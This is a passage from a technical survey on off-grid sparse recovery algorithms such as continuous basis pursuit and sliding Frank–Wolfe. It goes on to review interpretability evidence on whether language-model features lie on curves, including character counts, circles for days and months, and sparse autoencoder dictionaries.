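Interpolating between the grid points does not remove the effect. Continuous basis pursuit, which assumes positive weights, gives each grid point a second coefficient b_i that multiplies the derivative of the atom. If a_i is the ordinary coefficient and h the grid spacing, the estimated position is the grid point plus b_i/a_i, and the constraint |b_i| ≤ (h/2)a_i keeps it within half a grid step. The problem is still convex and approximates the continuum better than the lasso does. But Duval and Peyré prove that when the noise is small and λ is at most proportional to h³, the method also typically returns pairs of atoms,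 one inside the grid cell and the other at its edge.

For denoising, a grid several times finer than the Fourier bins is nearly as accurate as a gridless method and much faster. It also locates well-separated atoms to within about a grid step. For more precision, one can average the positions of each pair of neighboring active grid points, weighted by their coefficients, or use a gridless method, whose position errors can keep shrinking as the noise decreases.

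Even with very little noise, the solution on a grid can have twice as many nonzero coefficients as there are atoms, so Bhaskar and colleagues keep only the largest coefficient in each cluster. This merging cannot distinguish one atom split across neighbouring grid points from two real atoms a grid step apart. On a fine grid that matters little, because the gridless method cannot reliably separate two atoms that close together in noise either.

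## What can be done when no semidefinite program exists?

Many instruments produce atoms without the structure that the semidefinite program needs. A microscope may blur each molecule into a Gaussian spot, a relaxing sample may give a sum of decaying exponentials, and antennas may be irregularly spaced. The BLASSO and its certificates still apply to such atoms, but solving the problem requires other algorithms. Yang and colleagues note that gridless sparse methods for direction finding typically need a row of equally spaced antennas, possibly with some missing, while grid-based methods work for any array.

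The alternatives only require computing a(θ) and its derivative at any θ. Some keep a grid and estimate how far each atom lies from its grid point. Others keep a short list of atoms, adding new ones and adjusting their θ values.

A one-dimensional Gaussian spot is a convenient example. Let a(θ) be e^{−(t−θ)²/2} as a function of t, scaled to unit norm, with θ measured in standard deviations of the spot. The inner product of two such atoms is e^{−(θ−θ′)²/4}.

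### Correcting the position to first order

Suppose the true parameter is θ_j + δ, where θ_j is the nearest point of a grid with spacing h. Then δ lies between −h/2 and h/2. If the atom varies smoothly with θ, Taylor's theorem gives

a(θ_j + δ) ≈ a(θ_j) + δ a′(θ_j),

where a′ is the derivative with respect to θ. The error has length at most ½δ² times the largest value of ‖a″‖ between the two points. For the Gaussian atoms and h = 0.5, using the nearest grid point alone gives an error of up to 17.6% of the atom's length. Adding the derivative term reduces this to 2.7%.

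An atom with weight c contributes about c·a(θ_j) + d·a′(θ_j), with d = cδ. This is the model behind continuous basis pursuit, which Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli introduced in *Recovery of sparse translation-invariant signals with continuous basis pursuit* (2011). The full problem is

minimize ½‖x − Σ (c_j a(θ_j) + d_j a′(θ_j))‖² + λ Σ c_j subject to c_j ≥ 0 and |d_j| ≤ (h/2)c_j.

Besides limiting the shift, the bound on d_j discourages neighbouring grid points from sharing one atom.

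This problem is an ordinary lasso with nonnegative weights and a different list, which contains the two vectors a(θ_j) + (h/2)a′(θ_j) and a(θ_j) − (h/2)a′(θ_j) for each grid point. This is because every permitted pair (c_j, d_j) gives a mixture of these two vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to c_j. It is therefore less surprising that Duval and Peyré found that the method returns pairs of atoms, as the lasso does.

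### Replacing the straight line with an arc

Ekanadham and colleagues also propose polar interpolation, a more accurate version. It assumes that the inner product of two atoms depends only on the difference between their parameters. The curve a(θ) then lies on a sphere and bends equally everywhere, so a short piece of it is close to an arc of a circle.

Three points determine the circle: a(θ_j − h/2), a(θ_j) and a(θ_j + h/2). Let m_j be its centre, u_j the radius that points to a(θ_j), and v_j a radius perpendicular to u_j. Then

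a(θ_j + δ) ≈ m_j + cos(φ) u_j + sin(φ) v_j, with φ = 2αδ/h,

where α is the angle at the centre between the middle point and either end point.

An atom with weight c now has three coefficients, c, g = c·cos φ and s = c·sin φ. They satisfy g² + s² = c², which is not convex. Continuous basis pursuit relaxes this to g² + s² ≤ c² and adds g ≥ c·cos α, so the allowed region is the area between the arc and its chord. Standard software for second-order cone programs can solve the resulting problem. The shift then follows from φ = arctan(s/g).

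For the Gaussian atoms and h = 0.5, the arc reduces the error to about 0.09%. The user can instead fix the accuracy and widen the grid. For an error of at most 1%, the spacing can be about 0.03 with nearest grid points, 0.3 with the first-order correction and 1.1 with the arc. The arc needs three vectors per grid point, but its list is still about 13 times shorter than the list for nearest grid points.

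Ekanadham and colleagues tested the three methods on random sums of shifted copies of one waveform, with weights between 0.5 and 1.5. They ran 500 trials for each combination of spacing and λ. For every lasso result, some setting of the first-order method gave both a sparser solution and a smaller reconstruction error. Polar interpolation beat the first-order method in the same sense. It also missed fewer events and reported fewer false ones at all the noise levels tested.

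Without the restriction to nonnegative weights, the condition becomes |d_j| ≤ (h/2)|c_j|, which is not convex. For example, it allows c = 1 and c = −1 with d = h/2 in both cases, but not their average, c = 0 and d = h/2. For real weights, one can give each grid point a separate positive and negative part. The 2013 paper *Compressive Parameter Estimation for Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals Using Polar Interpolation* reformulates the convex problem for coefficients that are not real and nonnegative.

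Polar interpolation also needs the symmetry under shifts of the parameter. Decaying exponentials lack it in the decay rate θ but have it in log θ, because their inner product depends only on the ratio of the two rates. For dictionaries with several parameters, Ekanadham and colleagues suggest replacing the arc with a patch of a sphere, ellipsoid or torus. *Translation-invariant interpolation of parametric dictionaries* (2020) gives an interpolation scheme that outperforms a Taylor approximation for two-dimensional Gaussian spots.

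Even with the right symmetry, interpolation error limits accuracy. Fyhn, Dadkhahi and Duarte (2013), in *Spectral Compressive Sensing with Polar Interpolation*, estimated four tones at least one Fourier bin apart, using a grid five times finer than the bins. Without noise, the atomic norm's semidefinite program was the most accurate method, while the polar methods stopped improving once their error reached the level of the interpolation error. The polar methods did best with noise, but the semidefinite program in this test assumed exact data, so the result is little evidence of how atomic norm denoising would perform.

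Interpolation over the full grid took 47 seconds on average, compared with 8 for the semidefinite program. Fyhn and colleagues therefore first select a few promising atoms and interpolate only around them. This took 5 seconds without noise and 1.4 with noise.

### Estimating the shifts with a Bayesian model

Yang, Xie and Zhang's off-grid sparse Bayesian inference uses the same first-order model but no ℓ1 penalty. It models each weight c_j as a zero-mean Gaussian with its own unknown variance v_j, and each shift δ_j as uniform between −h/2 and h/2. If the estimate of v_j shrinks to zero, grid point j drops out of the solution.

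The algorithm alternates between three updates. First, it holds the variances and shifts fixed and computes the mean and covariance of the weights given the data, which have a closed form because the distribution is Gaussian. It then re-estimates each v_j from the mean square of c_j under this distribution, adjusted for a prior that favours small variances. Finally, it chooses the shifts that minimize the expected squared error within their bounds, which is a convex quadratic problem because the model is linear in the shifts when the weights are fixed.

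The weights may have any sign or phase here, since the shifts are separate unknowns with fixed bounds. The user also does not have to choose λ, and the algorithm can estimate the noise level along with the other unknowns. But the problem isn't convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. Each grid point has only one shift, so two atoms in the same grid cell appear as one or push weight into a neighbouring cell. The first-order error also remains. Each iteration requires solving a linear system with one equation per measurement.

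### Refining the grid around active points

Adaptive refinement avoids the approximation. It starts from a coarse grid and adds points only around the active ones. If each round halves the spacing, ten rounds make the grid about a thousand times finer around those points, and the number of grid points stays small if the signal has few atoms.

The coarse pass can fail if the atoms are narrow compared with the grid spacing. An atom between two grid points may then correlate with neither, so the method never refines the grid there. The later rounds have the same problems as any fine grid, in that the weights are poorly determined and single atoms are recovered as pairs.

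Denoyelle, Duval and colleagues mention safe rules, which remove a grid point only when a bound proves that its weight is zero. One can also look for missing atoms after each round by computing ⟨a(θ), r⟩ over the whole range of θ, where r is the residual. If its magnitude exceeds λ anywhere, the current solution violates the BLASSO's optimality condition and needs another atom. This check does not depend on the grid, so one can build an algorithm around it and drop the grid from the model.

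### The sliding Frank–Wolfe algorithm

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm minimizes a convex function over a bounded convex set. At each step, it replaces the function with its linear approximation, finds the point of the set where this approximation is smallest, and moves part of the way there.

For the BLASSO with data y, the zero measure has objective value ½‖y‖², so every solution lies in the bounded set of measures with total weight at most ‖y‖²/(2λ). A linear function on this set takes its smallest value at a single atom or at zero, so each step of the algorithm adds at most one atom. The plain version of the algorithm represents each atom of the solution as a cluster of atoms at slightly wrong positions.

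Bredies and Pikkarainen proposed moving the atoms between steps. Denoyelle, Duval and colleagues later developed this into the following algorithm in *The Sliding Frank-Wolfe Algorithm and its Application to Super-Resolution Microscopy* (2018). It starts with no atoms, so r = y.

1. Find the θ at which |⟨a(θ), r⟩| is largest. If this maximum is at most λ, stop.
2. Add the atom a(θ) to the list and refit all the weights by solving a lasso on the list.
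3. Move all the parameters and weights together by local descent on ½‖y − Σ c_k a(θ_k)‖² + λΣ|c_k|.
4. Remove atoms with zero weight, recompute r and return to step 1.

For step 1, Denoyelle and colleagues search a grid and then refine the best point with Newton's method. The grid only supplies a starting point, so its spacing does not limit the final accuracy.

Suppose the signal consists of two Gaussian atoms, one with weight 2 at θ = 0 and one with weight 1 at θ = 3, with no noise and λ = 0.1. The first pass finds the largest correlation at θ = 0.20, because the overlap with the second atom shifts the peak to the right. The fitted weight is 2.02. Since the list has only one atom, step 3 does not move it.

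In the second pass, the correlation with the residual is largest at θ = 3.15, where it equals 0.93. Refitting the weights gives 1.93 at 0.20 and 0.84 at 3.15. Step 3 then moves the atoms to 0.01 and 2.98, with weights 1.91 and 0.91. The correlation with the new residual does not exceed 0.1 anywhere, so the algorithm stops. The remaining errors come from the penalty and shrink with λ.

Without step 3, the atoms would have stayed at 0.20 and 3.15. The residual would then have had a correlation of 0.22 at θ = −1.1, and the algorithm would have added a third atom there, more than one spot width from any true atom.

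### What the algorithm guarantees

The stopping rule is exact. After step 3, the correlation ⟨a(θ), r⟩ equals λ times the sign of the weight at every atom on the list. If the correlation also stays between −λ and λ everywhere else, the current measure satisfies the optimality condition and therefore solves the BLASSO.

Denoyelle and colleagues prove that, before that point, the objective after k iterations exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by k. Steps 2 and 3 preserve this rate because they lower the objective at least as far as a plain Frank–Wolfe step would.

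Their main theorem states that the algorithm reaches the exact solution after finitely many iterations if the BLASSO has a unique solution with finitely many atoms, and if its certificate is below 1 in magnitude away from these atoms and has a nonzero second derivative at them.

The reason is that after step 3, η(θ) = ⟨a(θ), r⟩/λ equals 1 or −1 and has zero slope at every atom on the list. As the iterations approach the solution, η and its first two derivatives approach those of the certificate. Eventually |η| is below 1 except near the solution's atoms. Near each of these, |η| curves downwards and has only one point with zero slope, so the atom on the list must be at that point. Therefore |η| never exceeds 1, and the algorithm stops.

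The theorem does not bound the number of iterations. Denoyelle and colleagues report that, in practice, methods that move atoms typically need about as many iterations as there are atoms.

The guarantee assumes that step 1 finds the global maximum. A grid search can do this reliably for one parameter, but with 100 grid points per parameter, three parameters require a million points. Even if the algorithm solves the BLASSO exactly, the solution can contain the wrong atoms, for example when two atoms in the signal have opposite signs and are too close together.

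For decaying exponentials with positive weights, Denoyelle and colleagues show that the BLASSO can recover the right number of atoms without a minimum separation. The proof uses the function

1 − ((θ − θ₀)/(θ + θ₀))^{2K},

which equals 1 at the decay rate θ₀ and is smaller at every other positive rate. It acts as the certificate in the limit as K atoms cluster around θ₀.

However, the noise must be very low when the atoms are close. If the spacing of K atoms is proportional to t, the theorem allows noise up to a constant times t^{2K−1}. Halving the spacing therefore reduces the permitted noise by a factor of 8 for two atoms and 32 for three. The function is also flatter at larger θ₀, so faster decays are harder to resolve.

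Denoyelle and colleagues applied the algorithm to three-dimensional fluorescence microscopy, where some instruments encode depth through exponential decay. *Off-the-grid covariance-based super-resolution fluctuation microscopy* (2021) uses the same algorithm for microscopy of molecules that fluctuate in brightness.

### Other ways to add and move atoms

Boyd, Schiebinger and Recht's alternating descent conditional gradient method is very similar to sliding Frank–Wolfe (conditional gradient is another name for Frank–Wolfe). It limits the total weight directly instead of penalizing it, and it alternates between refitting the weights and moving the parameters, while sliding Frank–Wolfe updates both at once. Denoyelle and colleagues call this second difference small but crucial, because their proof of termination in finitely many steps depends on the simultaneous update. The objective still converges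 at the 1/k rate with alternating updates, so the practical difference may be small.

Newtonized orthogonal matching pursuit, by Mamandipoor, Ramasamy and Madhow, estimates frequencies without a penalty on the weights. It picks the strongest frequency on an oversampled Fourier grid and refines it by Newton's method. It then revisits the earlier frequencies in turn and refits all the amplitudes by least squares.

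A few Newton steps are enough to refine a frequency estimate from a grid search. For a single noiseless tone and a grid four times finer than the Fourier bins, the initial estimate is at most 0.125 bins off. One Newton step on the squared correlation reduces this error to about 0.011 bins, and a second reduces it to less than 0.00001 bins.

Without a penalty, the amplitudes do not shrink towards zero. But the method does not minimize a convex objective, so it has no certificate that the chosen atoms are optimal and needs a separate stopping rule. *Inferring sparse representations of continuous signals with continuous orthogonal matching pursuit* uses a similar cycle of selection and refinement to find the times and sizes of spikes in neural recordings.

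Chizat analyses an approach that starts with many atoms instead of adding them one by one. These atoms, called particles, are spread over the whole parameter range with small positive weights c_i = w_i². Gradient descent then updates all the w_i and θ_i together. The gradient with respect to w_i is proportional to w_i(λ − ⟨a(θ_i), r⟩), so a particle gains weight where its correlation with the residual exceeds λ and loses weight where it is lower. Each particle also moves towards higher correlation. A second set of particles with negative sign can be added to allow signed weights.

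This removes the global search in step 1 of the sliding algorithm, but the initial particles must cover the parameter range densely enough. Chizat proves convergence to the global minimum under a condition similar to the one on the certificate above, and shows that the error eventually falls exponentially. The number of particles required for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so high-dimensional θ remains difficult.

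### Mixing different families of atoms

All the methods so far assume one formula for a(θ). *Beyond the Grid* (Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn, 2026) extends the approach to a library of formulas. Its method, Continuous Dictionary Pursuit, decomposes a time series into sine, square and sawtooth waves, straight lines, exponentials, Gaussian bumps and steps. A second version also allows products of two atoms, such as a sine wave that fades out.

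At each iteration, the method creates ten candidate atoms from different families. It takes the starting frequencies of the periodic candidates from peaks in the residual's Fourier transform. After a few steps of local optimization, the method keeps the candidate that leaves the smallest error and optimizes it fully. Occasionally, it readjusts all the atoms together.

Square waves and steps have jumps, which rule out gradient-based optimization of their positions. The method therefore starts with smooth versions and gradually sharpens them. It does not penalize the weights, and the user sets the number of atoms.

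In the off-grid test, the signal was a sum of two sine waves, with frequencies 5.8 and 10.3 and amplitudes 1.5 and 1, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. Both frequencies fall between Fourier bins. The method estimated them as 5.8001 and 10.3001, and its mean squared error against the clean signal was 0.00007. Orthogonal matching pursuit with a fixed Fourier dictionary had an error of 0.36, which is 22% of the signal's power.

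A finer grid would probably have closed most of this gap. On a grid ten times finer than the bins, the 0.4% misfit calculated earlier would correspond here to a mean squared error of about 0.00003. The grid would still return at least two frequencies for each tone, so the clearer advantage of the continuous method is that each atom has a readable frequency.

Other synthetic tests gave less precise parameters. For a damped sine wave, the method found a decay rate of 1.39 instead of the true 1.5.

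On real data, the benefit depends on the signal and the number of atoms. Janssen and colleagues tested the method on 13 series, including electricity use, traffic, weather and exchange rates. With three atoms, its median error on later, unseen parts of the series was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for sliding Frank–Wolfe and 1.05 for Newtonized orthogonal matching pursuit. With ten atoms, the three methods were close, and with 40, sliding Frank–Wolfe was better, at 0.68 compared with 0.89.

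The full library compares less favourably on the data used for fitting. With five atoms, Newtonized orthogonal matching pursuit, which uses only sine waves, fitted 8 of the 13 series more closely.

Janssen and colleagues also ran their method with sine waves only, to separate the effects of the library and the optimization. On strongly periodic series, this version matched the other continuous methods almost exactly, and they conclude that the optimizers are equivalent. But their results for less periodic series do not support this. On the exchange-rate series, the sine-only version had an error of 0.145, while Newtonized orthogonal matching pursuit, also with sine waves, had 0.055. Adding the other families to the sine-only version reduced its error to 0.066, so in this case the library mostly made up for a weaker fit with sine waves.

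The fixed-atom baseline was morphological component analysis, which splits a signal between several dictionaries. All its atom parameters were fixed on grids, and only the weights were fitted. Its median fitting error was 0.59 with five atoms and 0.34 with 40, compared with 0.43 and 0.16 for the continuous method. On unseen data, its errors were 1.3 to 1.7, compared with 0.62 to 0.94 for the continuous method.

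Janssen and colleagues attribute the whole gap to continuous optimization because, they say, both methods use the same families. But they describe the frozen version as containing only polynomial trends, sine waves and Gaussian bumps, with no square waves, sawtooth waves or steps. It also used a different fitting algorithm, so the comparison supports continuous parameters but does not isolate their effect.

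The frozen version was much faster, at one or two seconds per series. With 40 atoms, the continuous method took 417 seconds, while the other two continuous methods each took more than 1,700. But the faster of these ran on graphics processors and the other two on ordinary processors, so we can't tell from these times which algorithm needs less computation.

When Sliding Frank–Wolfe used many atoms, it also produced nearly identical ones with huge weights that cancelled each other. The BLASSO should prevent this, because the sum of the absolute weights cannot exceed ‖y‖²/(2λ) if the objective never rises above its starting value. The huge weights therefore suggest λ was very small in these tests.

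Janssen and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains after K atoms, but computing it requires the correlations between the chosen atoms and the residuals. The bound therefore shows how much each atom contributed after the fit and does not predict success in advance. They state that guaranteeing recovery of the true atoms from mixed families remains an open problem for all methods of this kind.

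Separating the parameters within each family would not be enough for such a guarantee. A symmetric square wave and a sine wave with the same frequency have an inner product of up to 0.90, and adding a few sine waves at odd multiples of that frequency makes the match closer. A single square wave and a sum of several sine waves can therefore describe the same noisy signal almost equally well. When the researchers refitted their method to different time windows, the frequencies of recurring periodic atoms hardly changed, but the type of waveform matched the most common choice in only 76% of cases.

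## How good is the evidence that neural network features lie on curves?

We have no formula for a(θ) in neural networks, so researchers first have to find out from the activations whether a concept follows a curve and whether the network's output depends on that curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines one case in unusual detail: how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width.

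### Counting characters in a line

To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters since the last break, the line width and the length of the next word. It receives none of these directly, because its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words encoded as integers.

The researchers replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. They then averaged the activations after the second layer over all positions with the same character count, which gave 150 mean vectors. Using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, they found that six dimensions hold 95% of the variance of these means. In this subspace, the means trace a twisting curve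 that looks like a helix in its first three dimensions.

Linear regression on the activations after the first layer also predicts the count, explaining 98.5% of its variance. This is compatible with a helix, because a helix advances steadily along its axis. A good linear fit therefore doesn't prove that a concept lies on a straight line.

The researchers also used a dictionary of ten million features, trained with a method related to the SAE. Ten of these features track the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two are active at once. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the ten feature directions.

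The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the model uses this subspace. In the first, they set the subspace component of the activations to zero, which made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the second, they used a text whose current line had 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", did not fit. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the mean vector for the true character count and added the mean vector for another count. Changing only the component in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

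The interventions are good evidence that the line breaks depend on position in this subspace, but weaker evidence about individual activations, because averaging removes everything else that varies from token to token. Classifiers that predict the character count from single activations have a root-mean-square error of five characters, so a typical activation gives only an approximate position on the curve.

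The best evidence that the curvature matters comes from the model's attention heads, which compare activations at different positions in the text. A head applies a linear map to each of two vectors and takes the inner product of the results. Character count and line width each have their own curve, and one head's maps rotate these curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between matching vectors is at most about 0.25 before the maps and close to 1 afterward. The inner product is therefore large when the line is almost full. If each number lay along a single direction, the inner product would multiply the two numbers, so it would keep growing as they increased instead of peaking where they are nearly equal.

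### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for nearby counts are similar. As counts get further apart, the inner product of their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues explain these ripples as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable. Giving each of 150 counts its own orthogonal direction would use 150 dimensions. Placing them all along one direction would either require a huge range of vector lengths or leave gaps too small to distinguish in noise.

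Their toy model uses values arranged in a circle. Ideally, each value's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, which is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. The similarity of two vectors then depends only on the angle δ between their values, so the eigenvectors of the table of similarities are sinusoids. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant term and the two lowest frequencies. If only very close values should be similar, the remaining similarity is approximately

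(1 + 2cos δ + 2cos 2δ)/5.

This equals 1 at δ = 0, falls to −0.25 at about 104° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. It is the Dirichlet kernel for five samples, so the curve has the same shape as the one traced by sinusoidal atoms with N = 5, and the ripples are the kernel's side lobes. Ripples also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled all the others.

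### Days and months on a circle

In the earlier paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found curves without choosing the concepts in advance. They took SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the SAEs' directions by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined two-dimensional projections of the results. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

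Engels and colleagues looked for features that do not split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude, for example, would count as two features if they varied independently. Dog breeds would also split if each had its own direction and only one was active at a time. The researchers scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how hard each was to split in either way, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other examples that they could interpret, and did not know whether their method had missed some or few exist.

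They then tested the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations' five main directions of variation to a circle, moved the starting day or month to the angle of a different one, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so having a circle does not mean that a network can calculate with it.

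The seven day names give only seven points, which alone do not establish a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues therefore added phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the early phrase lay closer to the previous day and the late phrase closer to the next, so at least some positions between the names are meaningful.

However, a network can have such a circle without doing its arithmetic by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which also has circles for days and months. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. At the last token, the sum appears in layer 18, but the circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25.

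When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the network typically answered February. When they copied in the other direction, from month questions into addition prompts, the network produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

This result is compatible with the earlier interventions, because the month on the input circle still determines which number enters the sum. The sum also has a circular representation, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Llama therefore computes with periodic curves, but their periods come from decimal numbers rather than the calendar.

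A network can also represent a feature on a curve but compute with it along a straight line. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on choosing the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but changing them along a single direction for each number is enough to change the answer. The network adds the two numbers' vectors, which places each pair at a point in a plane. Twelve neurons in two layers then do much of the comparison, first over small ranges and then over the whole range.

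Hindupur and colleagues note that they show these directions are sufficient but not that they are necessary, since the network may compute the same answer in other ways. They also limit the conclusion to ordered concepts that do not repeat. Even so, Claude and Qwen both compare two numbers, and the known mechanism depends on curvature only in Claude. A curve in the activations is therefore not enough to infer how the network computes.

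### Where the shapes come from

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) assumes that a continuous, one-to-one map φ takes each value z of a concept to a unit vector φ(z). The vectors then form a shape with the same topology as the concept, such as an open curve for years or a closed loop for hues.

With one more assumption, distance along the curve is also proportional to distance between the concept's values. Suppose the vectors for two nearby values at distance d have cosine similarity g(d²), where g is smooth and decreasing at zero. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity g are √(2 − 2g) apart, and g(0) = 1, so a small step d in the concept moves the vector by about √(−2g′(0)) · d. Adding up many small steps gives the proportionality. Distance along the curve is the Fisher distance used earlier to measure how far apart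 atoms are.

Modell and colleagues also give a reason for the curve to bend through extra dimensions. The next layer applies linear maps to the activation. These can recover z from a simple arc, but they can recover z² or higher powers as well only if the curve uses more dimensions.

In GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, the years' order along the curve has a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. Modell and colleagues found loops for colours and dates in text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. They also plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles bend into the third dimension. This matters for sparse recovery because two simultaneous atoms on a flat circle are impossible to tell from one.

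*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a 2026 paper, traces such shapes to symmetries in text. For example, suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how many months apart they are. The table of these frequencies then has sinusoidal eigenvectors, like the table of similarities in the toy model, and compressing it to a few dimensions can place the months around a loop. Twelve separate words with these statistics can produce the loop, so the loop alone does not show that the network represents a continuous quantity.

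Bhalla and colleagues found more curved shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B by varying one concept at a time in fixed sentence templates. Their examples include age, temperature, days and colours. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface organized by hue and lightness. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models represent the positions of stars and constellations on a sphere.

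Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually between the averages for different values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of related outputs changed smoothly. This is evidence that these regions of activation space affect the output. It is weaker evidence of curvature, because output probabilities are a continuous function of the activation and would also change gradually on a path between two unrelated directions. Comparing a path along the curve with a straight path between the same points would be a stronger test.

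### Activations as sums of points on curves

An activation usually has to represent several concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues model it as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ m_i, with i running over a small set of active concepts.

Each m_i is a point on concept i's curve or surface. If all of these shapes are rays from the origin, the model reduces to the usual weighted sum of fixed directions. Modell and colleagues write each concept's strength as a separate factor ρ_i > 0, which gives Σ ρ_i φ_i(z_i). This sum has the same form as the signal model Σ c_k a(θ_k), except that each concept has its own unknown curve and contributes at most one atom.

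Bhalla and colleagues adopt this model as a case precise enough for proofs, and do not claim that networks satisfy it. Even their use of "manifold" in its strict mathematical sense is a working assumption.

The line-break study gives some direct support for the idea that an activation is a sum of points on curves. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. When their mean vectors are added, a flat boundary separates the words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the test involves only two quantities from the same task, so it doesn't show whether a few curves, chosen from thousands, account for everything in a typical activation.

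### The case for discrete features

Most of these examples began with a concept the researchers already knew. If the inputs differ mainly in one ordered quantity, PCA tends to show that quantity, so successful cases are weak evidence of how common curved features are. The methods have similar limits. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, fits curves only to concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, because it is unclear how to extend the fitting to unordered ones such as animals. The objection about known concepts applies less to Engels and colleagues' search, but that search found few examples.

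Discrete features can also produce curves. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) notes that concepts with fixed directions can form nonlinear structures if their coefficients are strongly correlated. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg demonstrate this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), using 366 dates and an SAE with 131,072 features. They selected twelve features related to months and recovered the curved arrangement of the dates by applying PCA to the strengths of these features, ignoring their directions. They did the same for 374 colours with eight features, but they chose both sets of features by inspecting the data.

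Their main evidence for discrete features is that many features found by small SAEs also appear in larger ones. If a network builds its activations from a finite list of features, their theory predicts that a small SAE finds the most common features and that larger SAEs find these and rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two text embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

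A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Passing this test is weak evidence against curves, because a finer set of directions along a curve would also include one close to each old direction. Peng and colleagues' second test compares when features are active. If a larger SAE divided a rarely active feature's range into 32 equal parts, the original feature would have a correlation of only about 0.18 with each part. But 60% of the features in one model and 66% in the other kept a match with a correlation of at least 0.7 at every larger size. This is good evidence that most of these features do not keep splitting as the dictionary grows.

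Peng and colleagues' result is not clear evidence against curves, though. Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, so features that cover parts of a curve can also persist across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, and they suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report discrete features for position in space, which is a continuous quantity. They trained an SAE with 512 features on Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. Most features were active in stripes along one axis, and each indicated whether a point lay in certain regions, although three features could in principle represent the three coordinates.

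Miao and colleagues then removed features in steps of 5%, in 848,000 tests on 53,000 objects. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. The rise was sharper for features with a larger effect. As the researchers removed a position feature, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. They conclude that the features behave like switches.

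The same observations would fit a curve covered by many directions, each active on a small part of it. Removing one of these directions would push the activation off the curve rather than along it, which could explain a sudden change in the reconstruction. The stripes may partly come from the input, because Dora-VAE applies a positional encoding to the coordinates. The SAE can also make a continuous position look like a set of separate regions, because it has a finite list of directions and only about eight are active at a time.

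## What does a fixed list of directions do with a curved feature?

If a network represents the hour of the day on a circle, a fixed list of directions can reconstruct the activations accurately in two ways. It can use a few directions that span the circle's plane, with coefficients that change gradually with the hour, but then someone has to read the coefficients together to tell the time. Or it can use many directions, each active only for hours near the one it points at. Someone inspecting these directions would find a separate feature for "around three o'clock" but none that represents the hour in general.

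### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues call the first way capture. An SAE captures a feature manifold if a small, fixed group of directions can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error ε. The group must have no more directions than the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the manifold. This limit is two for a circle and three for a helix, even though a single number specifies a position on either curve.

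The second way is tiling, which takes two forms. In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch of the curve, and distant points share almost no active directions. In dilution, several directions are active at each point, the active sets at different points overlap heavily, and there are many more directions than dimensions in the subspace. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose curve lies in six dimensions, are a mild case of tiling.

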